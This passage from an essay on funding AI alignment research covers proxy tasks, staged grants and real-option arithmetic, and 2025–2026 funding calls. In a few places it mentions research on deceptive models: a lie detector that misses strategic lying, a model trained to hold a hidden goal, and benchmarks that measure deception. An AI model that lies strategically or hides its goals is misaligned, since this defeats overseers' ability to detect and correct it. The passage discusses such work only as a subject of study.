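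Unlike a time-box, the 6-to-18-month window concerns when the results should matter, so a researcher could explore for three months without a proxy task and still be within it. The team's reasons for the change also concern urgent demand for its skills and don't suggest that free exploration had failed, so the change is weak evidence for DeepMind's two weeks. It does show that a team with a good record of exploring can still decide to explore closer to a use.

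### Gaming the proxy

A researcher who works hard enough on a proxy task can do well on it without getting any closer to the real goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that only flags cases where a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test made of such cases but miss a model that lies strategically. The team advises researchers to ask beforehand whether success on the task would really convince them that they had got closer to the goal, to keep looking for ways they could do well on the task without making that progress, and to replace the task when that happens.

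Some evidence suggests that good proxies can remain useful under heavy optimisation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, by working directly to improve scores on public safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not aimed at, in longer audits of the model's behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, which we would not expect if the agents had merely learned to exploit the benchmarks. A funder could likewise ask for a second test that the researcher does not get to optimise. But Chen and colleagues deliberately picked failures that are already easy to measure. They contrast these with problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where people struggle to judge whether a method has worked. Alignment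 researchers most need proxies for problems of this second kind.

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, worries instead that when research is judged by tasks, task performance gradually replaces understanding as the aim. Researchers who study a model's internals spend a lot of time and effort doing so, then compete on the chosen task against people who only look at its outputs. The work that survives is the work that beat simpler methods, whether or not it taught anyone how the model works.

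Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues, who did not know the goal, to find it. The reply is good in principle, but the experiment also shows that such tasks are hard to design. The data available to the searchers included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions relied mainly on a clever document search.

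### Would Newton have passed?

In the forum discussion of DeepMind's post, one alignment researcher objected to choosing work by its theory of change, arguing that it is nearly impossible to give one in advance for the most important breakthroughs. The researcher said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and that thinking only about plans that might produce results within ten years would have made things worse.

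Defenders of the team's approach answered that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements. They thought these could greatly reduce the risk from AI, even if nothing ever "solves" alignment. One acknowledged that a completely new way of thinking might achieve more, or might waste a lot of time. The disagreement is partly about whether many partial measures can add up to safety or whether safety depends on a deep theory of intelligence that nobody has yet. Tasks on today's models are a sensible guide if partial measures are enough, but if a deep theory is needed, researchers who only take on work with a visible use may never find it.

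The objection applies more strongly to focused projects than to exploratory ones, which don't need a detailed theory of change at the start. Newton could have produced a prediction that others could test, but he would have needed more than two weeks.

A recent interpretability project shows what slow exploration can produce. For *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata spent many months studying individual neurons, the units that make up a network. Many researchers had concluded that most neurons do several unrelated jobs at once, which makes networks very hard to read directly. Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, an image model that much of this view was based on, and now thinks the model's design was mostly responsible. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, the share of readable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 percent. In preliminary checks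 on a modern language model, about 90 percent of the neurons' roles seemed to have one main purpose.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, it is the kind of result that defenders of curiosity hope for, and DeepMind's procedure might have discouraged it. The choice of setting could have been a bigger problem than the two-week limit. An old image classifier differs greatly from an advanced language model, and the DeepMind team asks for a more convincing case before anyone studies a system that different. The two-week limit might not have been an obstacle, since a prediction about the last layer would have made a good proxy task once he had the idea.

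Shone and Dunlap (2026) have already looked for practical uses of a similar idea. They argued in a companion piece that neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed, then tested them on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These were proxy tasks chosen after the discovery, much as DeepMind's team recommends, and the results are useful but not spectacular.

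### Curiosity and more capable AI

Another participant in the forum discussion agreed that curiosity drives great science, but saw this as part of the problem. Curiosity was arguably also the main driver of AI progress until money and power took over a few years ago. Telling more people to follow their curiosity could therefore do harm, even among safety researchers, unless they also think hard about strategy.

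The critic who had brought up Newton replied that early AI researchers really were trying to understand thought, and that deep learning took off when the field set that aim aside to pursue measurable results. On this account, something much closer to proxy tasks is to blame. The critic admitted that such a story is easy to tell in hindsight.

Understanding models has clearly helped to improve them in some cases. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay defending the field, lists several. It credits the discovery of induction heads (parts of a language model that copy what followed the same text earlier) with better designs for state space models, a rival to today's standard architecture. Another example is a 2013 method for seeing what an image classifier responds to, which its inventors used to build the best classifier of its day.

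A time-box does little to reduce the risk that a project will make models more capable. Reviewers check whether the researcher has found something true and useful, so a discovery that advances capabilities would pass easily. A funder who is worried about this risk has to assess it separately, and should do so before the results are public.

### Is there already too much basic science?

DeepMind's team agrees with its critics that the most important insights might come from undirected work, and that strict time limits might sacrifice some of them. It thinks some of the field should ideally do basic science, though team members disagree about how much. But because researchers tend to like curiosity-driven work, the team expects there to be more of it than its value justifies, and would like researchers at the margin to do something more practical.

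That argument depends on how much of this work is being done now, and the team gives only its impression, without a count. It can't easily tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. The forum critic had the opposite impression, that whole areas of AI safety no longer even try for the kind of understanding that could solve the problem.

Both could be right, because they describe different groups of people. The team mostly means interpretability, which attracts researchers who enjoy taking things apart. The critic mainly meant the rest of AI safety, where a lot of work aims to persuade governments or find cheap precautions that companies will accept. So a funder could reasonably ask interpretability applicants for a proxy task within weeks, while paying for more open-ended theory elsewhere.

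## Does it help to release research money in stages?

A researcher under staged review has more at stake than an employee working in a time-box, who can usually move to another project if the time-box ends badly. The funder has not yet paid most of the money, so a bad review can end both the work and the researcher's pay.

### From new products to research grants

The best-known form of staged review comes from Robert Cooper, a business professor who wanted companies to waste less money on new products. He first used the name Stage-Gate in print in 1988. In *The Stage-Gate Model*, Cooper compares the method to five-card stud, a kind of poker in which players see more cards as the bets get larger. A company first spends a little on desk research, then more on a business case, and only later pays for a prototype, field trials and a launch. Before each stage, senior managers decide whether to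 pay for it.

At every gate, the team knows in advance what evidence it must bring and what criteria the managers will apply. The managers, whom Cooper calls gatekeepers, can let a project go ahead, kill it, put it on hold or send it back. They must control the money and staff that the next stage needs, so that they can't approve a project and then leave it without resources. For the uncertainty project, with its $80,000 pilot and its request for $1 million more, a gate might look like this.

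| Part of the gate | Uncertainty project, month six |
|---|---|
| Evidence due | Test results, an impact story and a plan for the next two years |
| Criteria | On 500 new questions, the internal signal predicts wrong answers better than asking the model how sure it is |
| Who decides | The programme officer who chose the project and two outside researchers who did not |
| Go | The fund pays the next tranche |
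| Stop | The fund pays nothing more |
| Hold | The fund waits six months for access to a newer model |
| Send back | The researcher gets three more months to rule out that the signal tracks rare words |

Cooper cites a study in which 88 percent of American firms that develop products used Stage-Gate, and a more recent survey in which about 54 percent of such firms worldwide used it or a similar process. His company sells the method, and in any case its popularity doesn't show that it works.

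The US Department of Energy brought the method into research funding. The National Academies' *Peer Review in Environmental Technology Development Programs* (1998) describes an office there that already had six stages, running from basic research to the use of a finished technology. The fullest instructions are the *Stage-Gate Innovation Management Guidelines* (2007) of the Industrial Technologies Program, which funded energy-saving technology for industry. The programme spent small sums at first on the technical points it was least sure of, much as Steinhardt advises researchers to start with the task most likely to fail. The criteria became stricter at each gate. Field staff and outside experts reviewed the results, and managers at headquarters made the final decision.

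Reviewers at the first of these gates required an impact story before any laboratory work began. They asked how much energy the idea would save, who would buy it and what the competing technologies were. The programme's reason was that research often fails to reach the market because people neglect business questions early on. That may be sensible for a better furnace, since people already buy furnaces. An alignment funder who copied the whole procedure would release money in stages but still demand an impact story at the start.

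The programme also told its managers that a well-run process could cut time to market by 30 percent or more. It took this figure from a website devoted to Stage-Gate.

Cooper, who invented the stage-gate process, thinks the ordinary version is wrong for basic research. In *Managing Technology Development Projects*, Cooper (2006) blamed unsuitable processes and financial criteria for such projects becoming rarer in company portfolios. He recommended a separate version with three stages and four gates, its own scorecards, and "strategic buckets" of money reserved for these projects.

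### What the right to stop is worth

Suppose a project costs 10, has a 0.1 chance of success and pays 60 if it succeeds. Funding it outright loses 4 on average, since 0.1 × 60 is 6.

Now let the first 1 of the 10 pay for a pilot. Good projects, meaning those that would succeed, pass the pilot 90 percent of the time, and bad ones pass 10 percent of the time. The funder pays the remaining 9 only after a pass. A pass happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and half of the passes are good projects, so the whole arrangement is worth

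0.09 × 60 − 0.18 × 9 − 1 = 2.78

The gain of 6.78 comes entirely from being able to stop the project. Economists call this a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to continue an investment.

Suppose next that the good projects develop slowly and only 30 percent of them have anything to show by the review. The value is then 0.03 × 60 − 0.12 × 9 − 1 = −0.28, and the funder should not start.

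| Arrangement | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Success rate of fully funded projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | – | 10% | −4 |
| Gate, fast work | 90% | 10% | 50% | 2.78 |
| Gate, slow work | 30% | 10% | 25% | −0.28 |

The gate breaks even when about 35 percent of good projects pass, and a funder could easily be below that level without noticing. In the last row, a quarter of the fully funded projects succeed, two and a half times the rate without a gate, and nobody sees what the stopped projects would have achieved. The reviewers made no mistakes, but the pilot ended before most of the evidence existed. Based on the pilot, they were right to spend the remaining 9 on projects that passed, which had a 25 percent chance of success, and to stop those that failed, which had an 8 percent chance.

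A longer pilot helps only if it is also cheap. Suppose a good project has a 30 percent chance of showing its first sign in any six months. After a year, 51 percent of good projects pass. If the second six months cost another 1, taken out of the remaining 9, staging still loses 0.07. If the funder instead spreads the original 1 over the whole year, staging gains 0.79, and over eighteen months it gains 1.54. Slow work therefore needs a low rate of funding for a long time, at least where the delay comes from thinking or waiting and extra money would not shorten it. Theoretical alignment research often fits this description. Experiments on large models may not, because a researcher with a tenth of the compute can't always run a smaller version of the experiment.

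A gate can also reduce the expected gain from a project that is worth funding outright. If the chance of success is 0.2, outright funding gains 2, but funding through the gate for slow work gains only 1.34. In that case a project that fails the pilot still has a 16 percent chance of succeeding, which is enough to justify spending the remaining 9. The funder should therefore continue despite the failure, but a rule that stops every project that misses a milestone would prevent this.

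Funders seldom do this arithmetic. Belz and Giga (2018), who applied an options model to NASA's portfolio in *Of Mice or Men*, note that agencies typically keep staged funding separate from any valuation of the portfolio. An alignment funder would have particular trouble estimating the pass rates, because it never learns which of its projects were good.

### Quarterly reviews at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for risky energy technology, reviews its projects more intensively than most public funders do. Its awards average $2.3 million, and programme directors see each team at least once a quarter. The most detailed account is the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), for which Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed the agency's internal records.

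Directors rate each project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover. Across all quarters in the data, 55 percent of ratings were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. A red project had a 34 percent chance of a better rating the next quarter.

ARPA-E rarely uses its power to end projects early. About 39 percent of projects had at least one quarter rated red, but the National Academies count only 25 early terminations among 440 completed projects, or 6 percent. (Elsewhere they give the number of completed projects as 234, so the rate could be as high as 11 percent.) Two red quarters in a row do not automatically end a project, and some projects that had them recovered and finished. Directors change projects much more often than they end them. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added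 or deleted, and the share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the database did not record changes to a milestone's target or date. On average, a project's budget grew by $0.2 million and its length by half a year.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, examined decisions to abandon, shrink or expand a project as real options. Staff responded more strongly to poor performance than to good performance, and they changed timelines more than budgets. Projects that had their time or budget cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects of similar final size. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that this kind of management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make public research funding more productive.

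Comparing the shortened projects with projects of similar final size rules out the explanation that they produced less simply because they had less money. The directors may instead have correctly picked out weak projects, or the cut itself may have done the damage, since a team that planned for three years and got two is worse off than one that planned for two from the beginning. ARPA-E also has no group of projects that ran without reviews. Work that takes a long time to mature lacks short-term outputs. The National Academies give the example of the search for a material that emits blue light efficiently, which eventually revolutionised lighting but took decades to show its full impact.

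The claim about risk at the start has better support. ARPA-E's directors don't have to follow the scores that outside reviewers give to proposals, and 49 percent of the projects they chose would not have been funded under a simple ranking by score. Among proposals with the same average score, directors favoured those on which the reviewers disagreed. The low-scoring choices had not done noticeably worse by 2015, although too few projects had been completed for a proper statistical test. A director who can change or end a project within months has less reason to avoid an unusual proposal.

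The National Academies committee also worried that ARPA-E could burden early-stage work by giving every team a commercialization adviser and commercialization milestones. It suggested making the full commercial plan optional, and requiring teams to describe possible products if they could prove that the technology was feasible. An alignment funder could likewise wait for evidence that an approach is feasible before requiring researchers to explain its possible impact.

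### Small-business grants

The strongest evidence on staged grants comes from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which 11 US federal agencies fund research at small firms. A firm competes for a small first grant and, if it wins, can apply for a much larger second one. Cohen et al. (2026) give the current limits as $305,000 and $2 million. In the period that the economist Sabrina Howell studied, the Department of Energy's grants were typically $150,000 for nine months, followed by $1 million over two years.

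Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, could estimate the grants' effects because of how the department awarded them. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing where the cutoff would fall, and a separate office then decided how many would win. A firm just above the cutoff should therefore resemble one just below it, except that it got the money. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version, gives the full details. It covered 7,436 firms, and a typical competition had about ten applicants and fewer than two winners. Howell described the results for the larger grant again in the NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*.

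| | First grant | Second grant |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $150,000 | $1 million |
| Chance of later venture capital | Rises from 10% to 19% | No measurable effect |
| Chance of earning revenue | Rises from 52% to 63% | No measurable effect |
| Patents | Large increase | Small increase |

One of Howell's findings supports the basic idea of a pilot. Apart from the effect of winning, a firm's rank did not predict how well it did, so the officials had learned little of use from reading the proposals. The nine months of work were much more informative. Howell attributes this to the prototype that the first grant paid for, which let investors see whether the technology worked. Oscilla Power, a Seattle firm with a design for generating electricity from waves, won a first grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive credited the tests the grant paid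 for.

The second stage worked badly. Nearly 40 percent of the firms that won a first grant never applied for the second. These were disproportionately firms that had already attracted venture capital, so the government had fewer of them to choose from. Howell blames the eligibility rules, which barred firms that had changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors. The first rule amounts to a binding theory of change, and it excluded firms that had learned from their pilot that the original plan was wrong.

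Howell recommended moving money from second grants to more first grants. The money for one second grant would fund six or seven first grants. An alignment funder should be careful about copying this, because the firms she studied could turn to venture capital once they had a working prototype. If the researcher with the uncertainty project gets a good result, few investors will want to pay for two more years and two engineers unless the result also makes a better product. The few funders who might pay are largely the ones who make the first grants. Howell's estimates for the second grant are also imprecise, and other studies of research grants to firms have had mixed results, with some finding no effect.

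The US Air Force's version of the programme shows that stages alone achieve little. Most of its competitions specified the product in detail, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost in both kinds of competition. Winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt the firm's technology and led to more innovation for civilian markets. Winning a conventional one had neither effect, though it tied firms more closely to the programme. The results differed partly because open competitions attracted newer firms, but open awards also did more for firms that had applied to both kinds. Both kinds of award came from the same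 staged programme, so the difference lay in how tightly the funder had specified the work. Open applicants still had to give a short impact story explaining why the Air Force would want their idea.

### Small first grants in global health

The Gates Foundation moved to staged grants after trying large ones. Its Grand Challenges in Global Health programme, which began in 2003, committed $460 million to 45 projects, according to Devex, an average of about $10 million each. HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates’ ‘Grand Challenges’* reported the foundation's estimate that 20 percent of the original projects were on track to have a real-world impact. Gates said this was about what he had expected.

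In 2008 the Gates Foundation started Grand Challenges Explorations for ideas at an earlier stage. It asked for only two pages and hid applicants' names from reviewers. The reviewers did not have to agree, so an idea could win if one of them strongly favored it. Winners got $100,000 and one chance to apply for up to $1 million more. The first funding period was eighteen months, three times as long as the pilot for the uncertainty project. The foundation planned two rounds a year, with about fifty awards in each.

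With these amounts, a fund that gives a second grant to one winner in ten spends half its money on each stage. The actual share of winners who received a second grant is hard to establish. *Great Ideas from Unexpected Places* (Gates, 2010) announced second grants for nine earlier winners, two years after the programme began. By February 2014 the foundation had made more than 800 grants in over 50 countries, according to *Grand Challenge Grants and the Gates Model* (Buchsbaum, 2014).

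The programme therefore shows that a funder can find hundreds of unusual ideas cheaply, but not that the second gate picked the right ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the scientists who narrowly won second grants with those who narrowly missed out. Comparing the 20 percent figure for large projects with a success rate for small ones would also be wrong, because an idea that costs about a hundredth as much to test can fail far more often and still be worth testing.

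### What venture capitalists do

Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies in return for shares, almost always pay in rounds. Paul Gompers studied 794 American companies for *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995). He found that investors checked more often on companies that did a lot of research and had few physical assets to sell if they failed. Companies that later went public had received more rounds and more money, as we would expect if investors stopped funding weaker companies. This evidence is also a correlation, and the successful companies may have received more rounds simply because they lasted longer.

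In 2006, Amazon began renting out computing power, which made some kinds of internet company much cheaper to start but not others. This allows a cleaner test of what a cheap pilot does. Michael Ewens, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018) that in the affected industries, investors began giving small amounts to more companies, supervised them less and abandoned more of them after the first round. Cheaper AI experiments might have a similar effect on alignment funding, though alignment funders don't have the customer and sales figures that investors can use when they decide on a second round.

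Staging also carries a risk that the worked example leaves out. A company that needs a second round may find that investors have no money by then. In a theoretical model, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf showed that investors who fear this will choose companies that are less innovative (*Financing Risk and Innovation*, 2017). If there is an even chance that the fund in the example can't pay the remaining 9, the value of its gate drops from 2.78 to 0.89. A funder can reduce this risk by setting aside money for later tranches when it makes the first grants, but it then has less for pilots.

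### Do researchers play safe to pass the gate?

The main objection to gates is that researchers will choose work that is sure to look good by the next one. Suppose a researcher can pick the bold project from the example or a safe one that also costs 10, works 80 percent of the time and returns only 14. Both face the gate that 90 percent of good projects and 10 percent of bad ones pass.

| | Bold project | Safe project |
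|---|---|---|
| Value to the funder | 2.78 | 2.42 |
| Chance of passing the gate | 18% | 74% |

The funder slightly prefers the bold project, but the researcher is four times as likely to keep her job with the safe one. The funder could keep paying her for some time after she fails a review, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does for investigators it drops. The safe project would still give her better odds of keeping her job, but failure would hurt her less, so her interest in the bold idea might outweigh the risk.

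Companies have made the same complaint. *Moving Beyond Stage-Gate Project Management* (Loch and Si, 2023) describes how BMW and Air France looked for other ways to run their most ambitious projects, because gates suit small improvements better than breakthroughs. There is less evidence about researchers. At ARPA-E, only 9 percent of projects were rated green in every quarter, so most teams had not negotiated milestones they were certain to meet. The ratings can't show whether those teams had turned down bolder projects before they applied.

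Small-business grants have produced a different kind of gaming, in which some firms live on government research awards for years while earning little from customers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Reauthorizing the Small Business Innovation Research Program Isn’t Enough* calls these firms mills. In Howell's data, seven companies had each submitted more than fifty applications. Such firms don't need to play safe to win second-stage funding, because they can keep applying for first-stage grants. An alignment fund with easy first grants would attract some applicants like this, but it could limit the problem by capping the number of pilots per person.

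There is also a strong argument that gates make bold research more likely. Manso's model shows that researchers explore more if the funder tolerates early failure. But *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) concludes that a funder who promises to tolerate failure will choose less radical projects. In the worked example, a fund that had promised never to stop would lose 4 on the bold project, so it would turn it down. Because tolerance makes researchers bolder but funders more cautious, the right amount depends on which group is limiting bold work. A fund that receives few bold proposals should promise more tolerance, and one that receives many but can't afford to back them should keep its right to stop.

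#### Lenient first gates

A funder can reduce the pressure on early work by making the first review easy to pass and the second one hard, roughly as Hughes does.

A more lenient review does little by itself to help with the slow projects. Suppose the reviewers accept sensible progress in place of a first result, so that 80 percent of good projects pass and 40 percent of bad ones. The value rises only from −0.28 to −0.16, because the funder now pays in full for so many bad projects. But suppose the funder pays only 3 of the remaining 9 after this lenient gate, and the last 6 after a second gate that 90 percent of the remaining good projects pass and 10 percent of the bad ones. The value then rises to 1.35. This arrangement gives slow work more time at a moderate cost, provided that the funder is really willing to stop at the second gate, when the team is bigger and has been working for longer.

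#### Judging what the team learned

ARPA-E's staff try not to judge a milestone only by whether the team met it. When a team misses one, staff ask what the team learned and whether the target was too ambitious, and they may change the target, move the date or drop the milestone. This makes an honest failure much less dangerous for the researcher. If she finds that the model's internal signal tracks rare words, she has nothing an overseer can use, but she has saved the fund $1 million.

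ARPA-E applies the same reasoning to teams that succeed, which may be less wise. When a team meets its milestones easily, the director may make the later ones harder. Teams that expect this have a reason to hold back good results until they need them.

It is also easy to claim that a failure was instructive. The National Academies retell the story that Thomas Edison, after more than 9,000 unsuccessful battery experiments, said he had found several thousand things that would not work. That would not have helped a funder decide whether to pay for the next thousand experiments. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the former head of ARPA-H, the American health research agency modelled on the defence department's DARPA, calls for failures that people can understand, including those of the funding agencies themselves.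 A workable test for a single grant is whether the result would change what a well-informed funder pays for next.

Reviewers can also judge the project and the researcher separately. If the uncertainty project produces a clear negative result, they have good reason to stop it and equally good reason to fund the researcher who found the result. If she can stay employed only by continuing the project, she will be tempted to describe the rare-word signal as a promising complication.

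#### Reviewers who did not pick the project

A reviewer who chose a project may be reluctant to admit it was a mistake. In Barry Staw's experiment *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students played a manager who had to divide research money between parts of a company. Students put the most new money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The worked example assumes that reviewers stop projects at the gate, which reviewers with this bias would seldom do.

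ARPA-E provides an accidental test of the remedy. Its programme directors normally serve for three years, so 70 percent of its projects got a new director along the way, usually someone who had not chosen them. If the original directors had been protecting their favourites, we would expect more terminations after a change. Goldstein and Kearney found no relationship between a change of director and either early termination or the project's final rating. This is weak evidence against favouritism, because there were only 25 terminations and a project that ends early has had less time to get a new director. The result is more reassuring about the change of director itself, which does not seem to wreck the work.

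But new reviewers do little to stop researchers from playing safe, and may even encourage it. The person who picked a strange idea already understands why it was worth trying, while a new reviewer has to be convinced in an afternoon. A panel with both kinds of reviewer, like the one in the table for the uncertainty project, is a compromise.

Staged review takes up reviewers' time. Former ARPA-E directors told the National Academies that they could each support roughly twenty projects, or about $46 million at the average award, with help from technical contractors and market advisers. Twenty pilots of $80,000 total $1.6 million. A fund that makes grants of that size can't afford quarterly expert reviews, so it will probably have to rely on a single review, when a researcher asks for much more money.

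## When do alignment funders ask for the impact story?

The large open calls for alignment research also have stages, but none of them postpones the impact story until a researcher asks for more money. Open Philanthropy and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, and a group of five organisations in 2026, all wanted to know how proposals related to AI risk before awarding any money. They differed in how much applicants had to explain and how much of the explanation the funder had already written.

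Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million in five months on grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) asked applicants to start with a 300-word expression of interest. If the staff liked it, they asked for research plans, a timeline and a budget. They could usually decide on a small grant after reading these and holding a short video call. For a larger grant, they wanted to discuss their biggest concerns with the applicant first. Open Philanthropy gave no dollar figure separating small grants from larger ones.

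AISI's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage application. In the first stage, applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem and another 500 for deliverables and timing. Reviewers judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. To count as actionable, a proposal had to outline "pathways for impact", such as how people would apply the findings. Shortlisted applicants then worked with a research sponsor from AISI on a full application.

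The 2026 call is about the risks from interactions among many AI agents working for different people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and Google.org as partners. Applications closed in August, and the funders expected to announce decisions in the autumn.

| | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Alignment Project, 2025 | Multi-agent fund, 2026 |
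|---|---|---|---|
| Grant size | $50,000 to $5 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Tier 1 up to $300,000, Tier 2 up to $1 million |
| Must applicants explain the impact? | Sometimes, and always for "moonshots" | Yes, at the first stage | Yes |
| Do small grants face easier questions? | Yes, with less discussion | No | Not officially |

The multi-agent fund describes Tier 1 as suitable for exploratory research and pilot studies. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists the same criteria for both tiers, including potential impact and well-defined milestones. No rule requires reviewers to be more lenient with pilots, though they may well be, since they weigh the criteria together.

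### Impact stories written by the funder

Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and explained why work in them might make AI safer. An applicant who chose one of these areas could largely rely on the funder's explanation. Staff might still ask her to connect her proposal to one of two broad aims: making AI agents of roughly human ability safe, or finding techniques that would still work on superintelligent systems.

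The researcher on the uncertainty project could have applied under "activation monitoring", the study of whether simple classifiers can detect a model's misbehaviour from its internal activity. The application would have needed a sentence or two about overseers rather than a four-step chain with probabilities.

Some of the listed topics had only a loose connection to risk. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the research areas, invited work on why neural networks perform so much better in practice than theory guarantees. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that such questions are not directly related to the risks from powerful AI, but hoped the answers would lead to better theories of how networks learn, which might help predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. This is close to funding undirected research, except that the funder has already explained how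 the work could bear on risk.

The multi-agent fund also accepts a fairly loose link to impact. A project can satisfy its impact criterion by advancing scientific understanding relevant to the call, even if it does not directly improve control of the risks. But the fund asks applicants why companies would not solve the problem for commercial reasons, a question the other two calls don't stress.

Applicants with ideas outside the funder's list have to explain much more. Open Philanthropy put such ideas in a category called "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" and asked applicants "why your agenda would meaningfully reduce risk if it goes well". Applicants also needed a strong record in a difficult field with little feedback, and a good argument that the central problems were tractable. Open Philanthropy warned that it would set a high bar, partly because earlier work of this kind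 had not made clear progress and partly because its staff might be unable to tell useful proposals from misguided ones.

An exploration budget would instead protect the least familiar ideas from the hardest questions. But Open Philanthropy's second reason is serious. A trial is only worth paying for if the funder can learn from the result, and reviewers who can't recognise a good proposal in some area will probably struggle to recognise a good result there too.

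A funder can stay ignorant this way indefinitely. Mendel (2025) says in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that when Coefficient Giving's technical safety team isn't funding something, there is a good chance that the team lacks the staff time or expertise to judge it. One reader, who had held three calls with the organisation, replied that they thought most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to see what might help with the hardest parts of alignment. The reader suggested that hiring one person with that understanding would roughly double the amount of really well-directed money. That is one critic's guess, but Mendel's team also describes new grantmakers as opening up whole areas of research that it had neglected.

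For moonshots, Open Philanthropy offered planning grants of three or six months. Recipients were to write about their proposal in more depth, consult advisers and find partners, and only in rare cases run a small pilot. A planning grant therefore mostly pays for a better-written impact story rather than time-limited exploration. A researcher whose main uncertainty is whether an effect exists needs money to run the experiment.

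### Does scrutiny grow with the size of the grant?

At Open Philanthropy it did, and a shortage of staff is a good reason. Mendel expected the technical safety team, which had three grant investigators, to make more than $140 million in grants in 2025, up from $40 million the year before. That is about $47 million per investigator, or roughly $1 million each per working week.

Suppose a thorough investigation takes two weeks and stops one worthless proposal in twenty that would otherwise have got money. In the same two weeks, the investigator could have arranged $2 million of other grants. If those grants would do 10 percent more good than the best later use of the money, the investigation costs the equivalent of $200,000. It is then worthwhile only for grants above

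$200,000 ÷ 0.05 = $4 million

The 10 percent and the one in twenty are invented figures, meant to show that the threshold depends on how busy the staff are. If the team had twice as many investigators for the same amount of money, the threshold would fall to $2 million.

This calculation assumes that the worst a grant can do is waste the money. A $50,000 project that makes AI systems more capable could do far more harm, so grant size is a poor guide to how carefully a funder should check for this danger.

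For research on designing language models that are easier to understand, the size of a project could decide whether the researcher had to give a full impact story. Applicants in this area had to show that their designs were easier to understand. If a project was large, Open Philanthropy might decide after the 300-word stage that it also had to meet the moonshot criteria. This is the closest any of the three calls comes to asking for the impact story only when a project grows. But researchers proposing a large project had to give the story before they got any money, when they had not yet learned anything from a smaller project.

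A grantmaker can also make a project grow and supply its impact story. Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of compute for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant for Gross and Rajashree Agrawal to try to found something in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should. They went on to start a company, Theorem. Mendel hoped the work would help defend against AI threats and reduce reward hacking. Investors valued the company highly, but their valuation is no evidence that the work will do either.

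Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a full list of the grants from its 2025 call or the number of applicants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 summary of the field's funders, says the organisation usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications. When a grantmaker approaches a researcher, somebody has already thought about impact, but the researcher may never have to write down the case for it.

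#### Larger grants and faster decisions

In 2026 some very large grants were approved quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes an initial $10 million for the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation. Under the 2025 call, it had aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal, even for requests of $50,000.

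The organisation was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and security that year, compared with $351 million in 2025. It shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Quick decisions can still be careful, since it takes less time to assess somebody with an extraordinary record. But scrutiny then depends on how much the funder trusts the applicant as well as on how much money is at stake.

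Coefficient Giving is looking for people to found AI safety organisations through *Project Tailwind*, its main new call of 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of funding.

| Funding | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop and test an idea over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
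| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Expand a proven team or back an exceptional new one |

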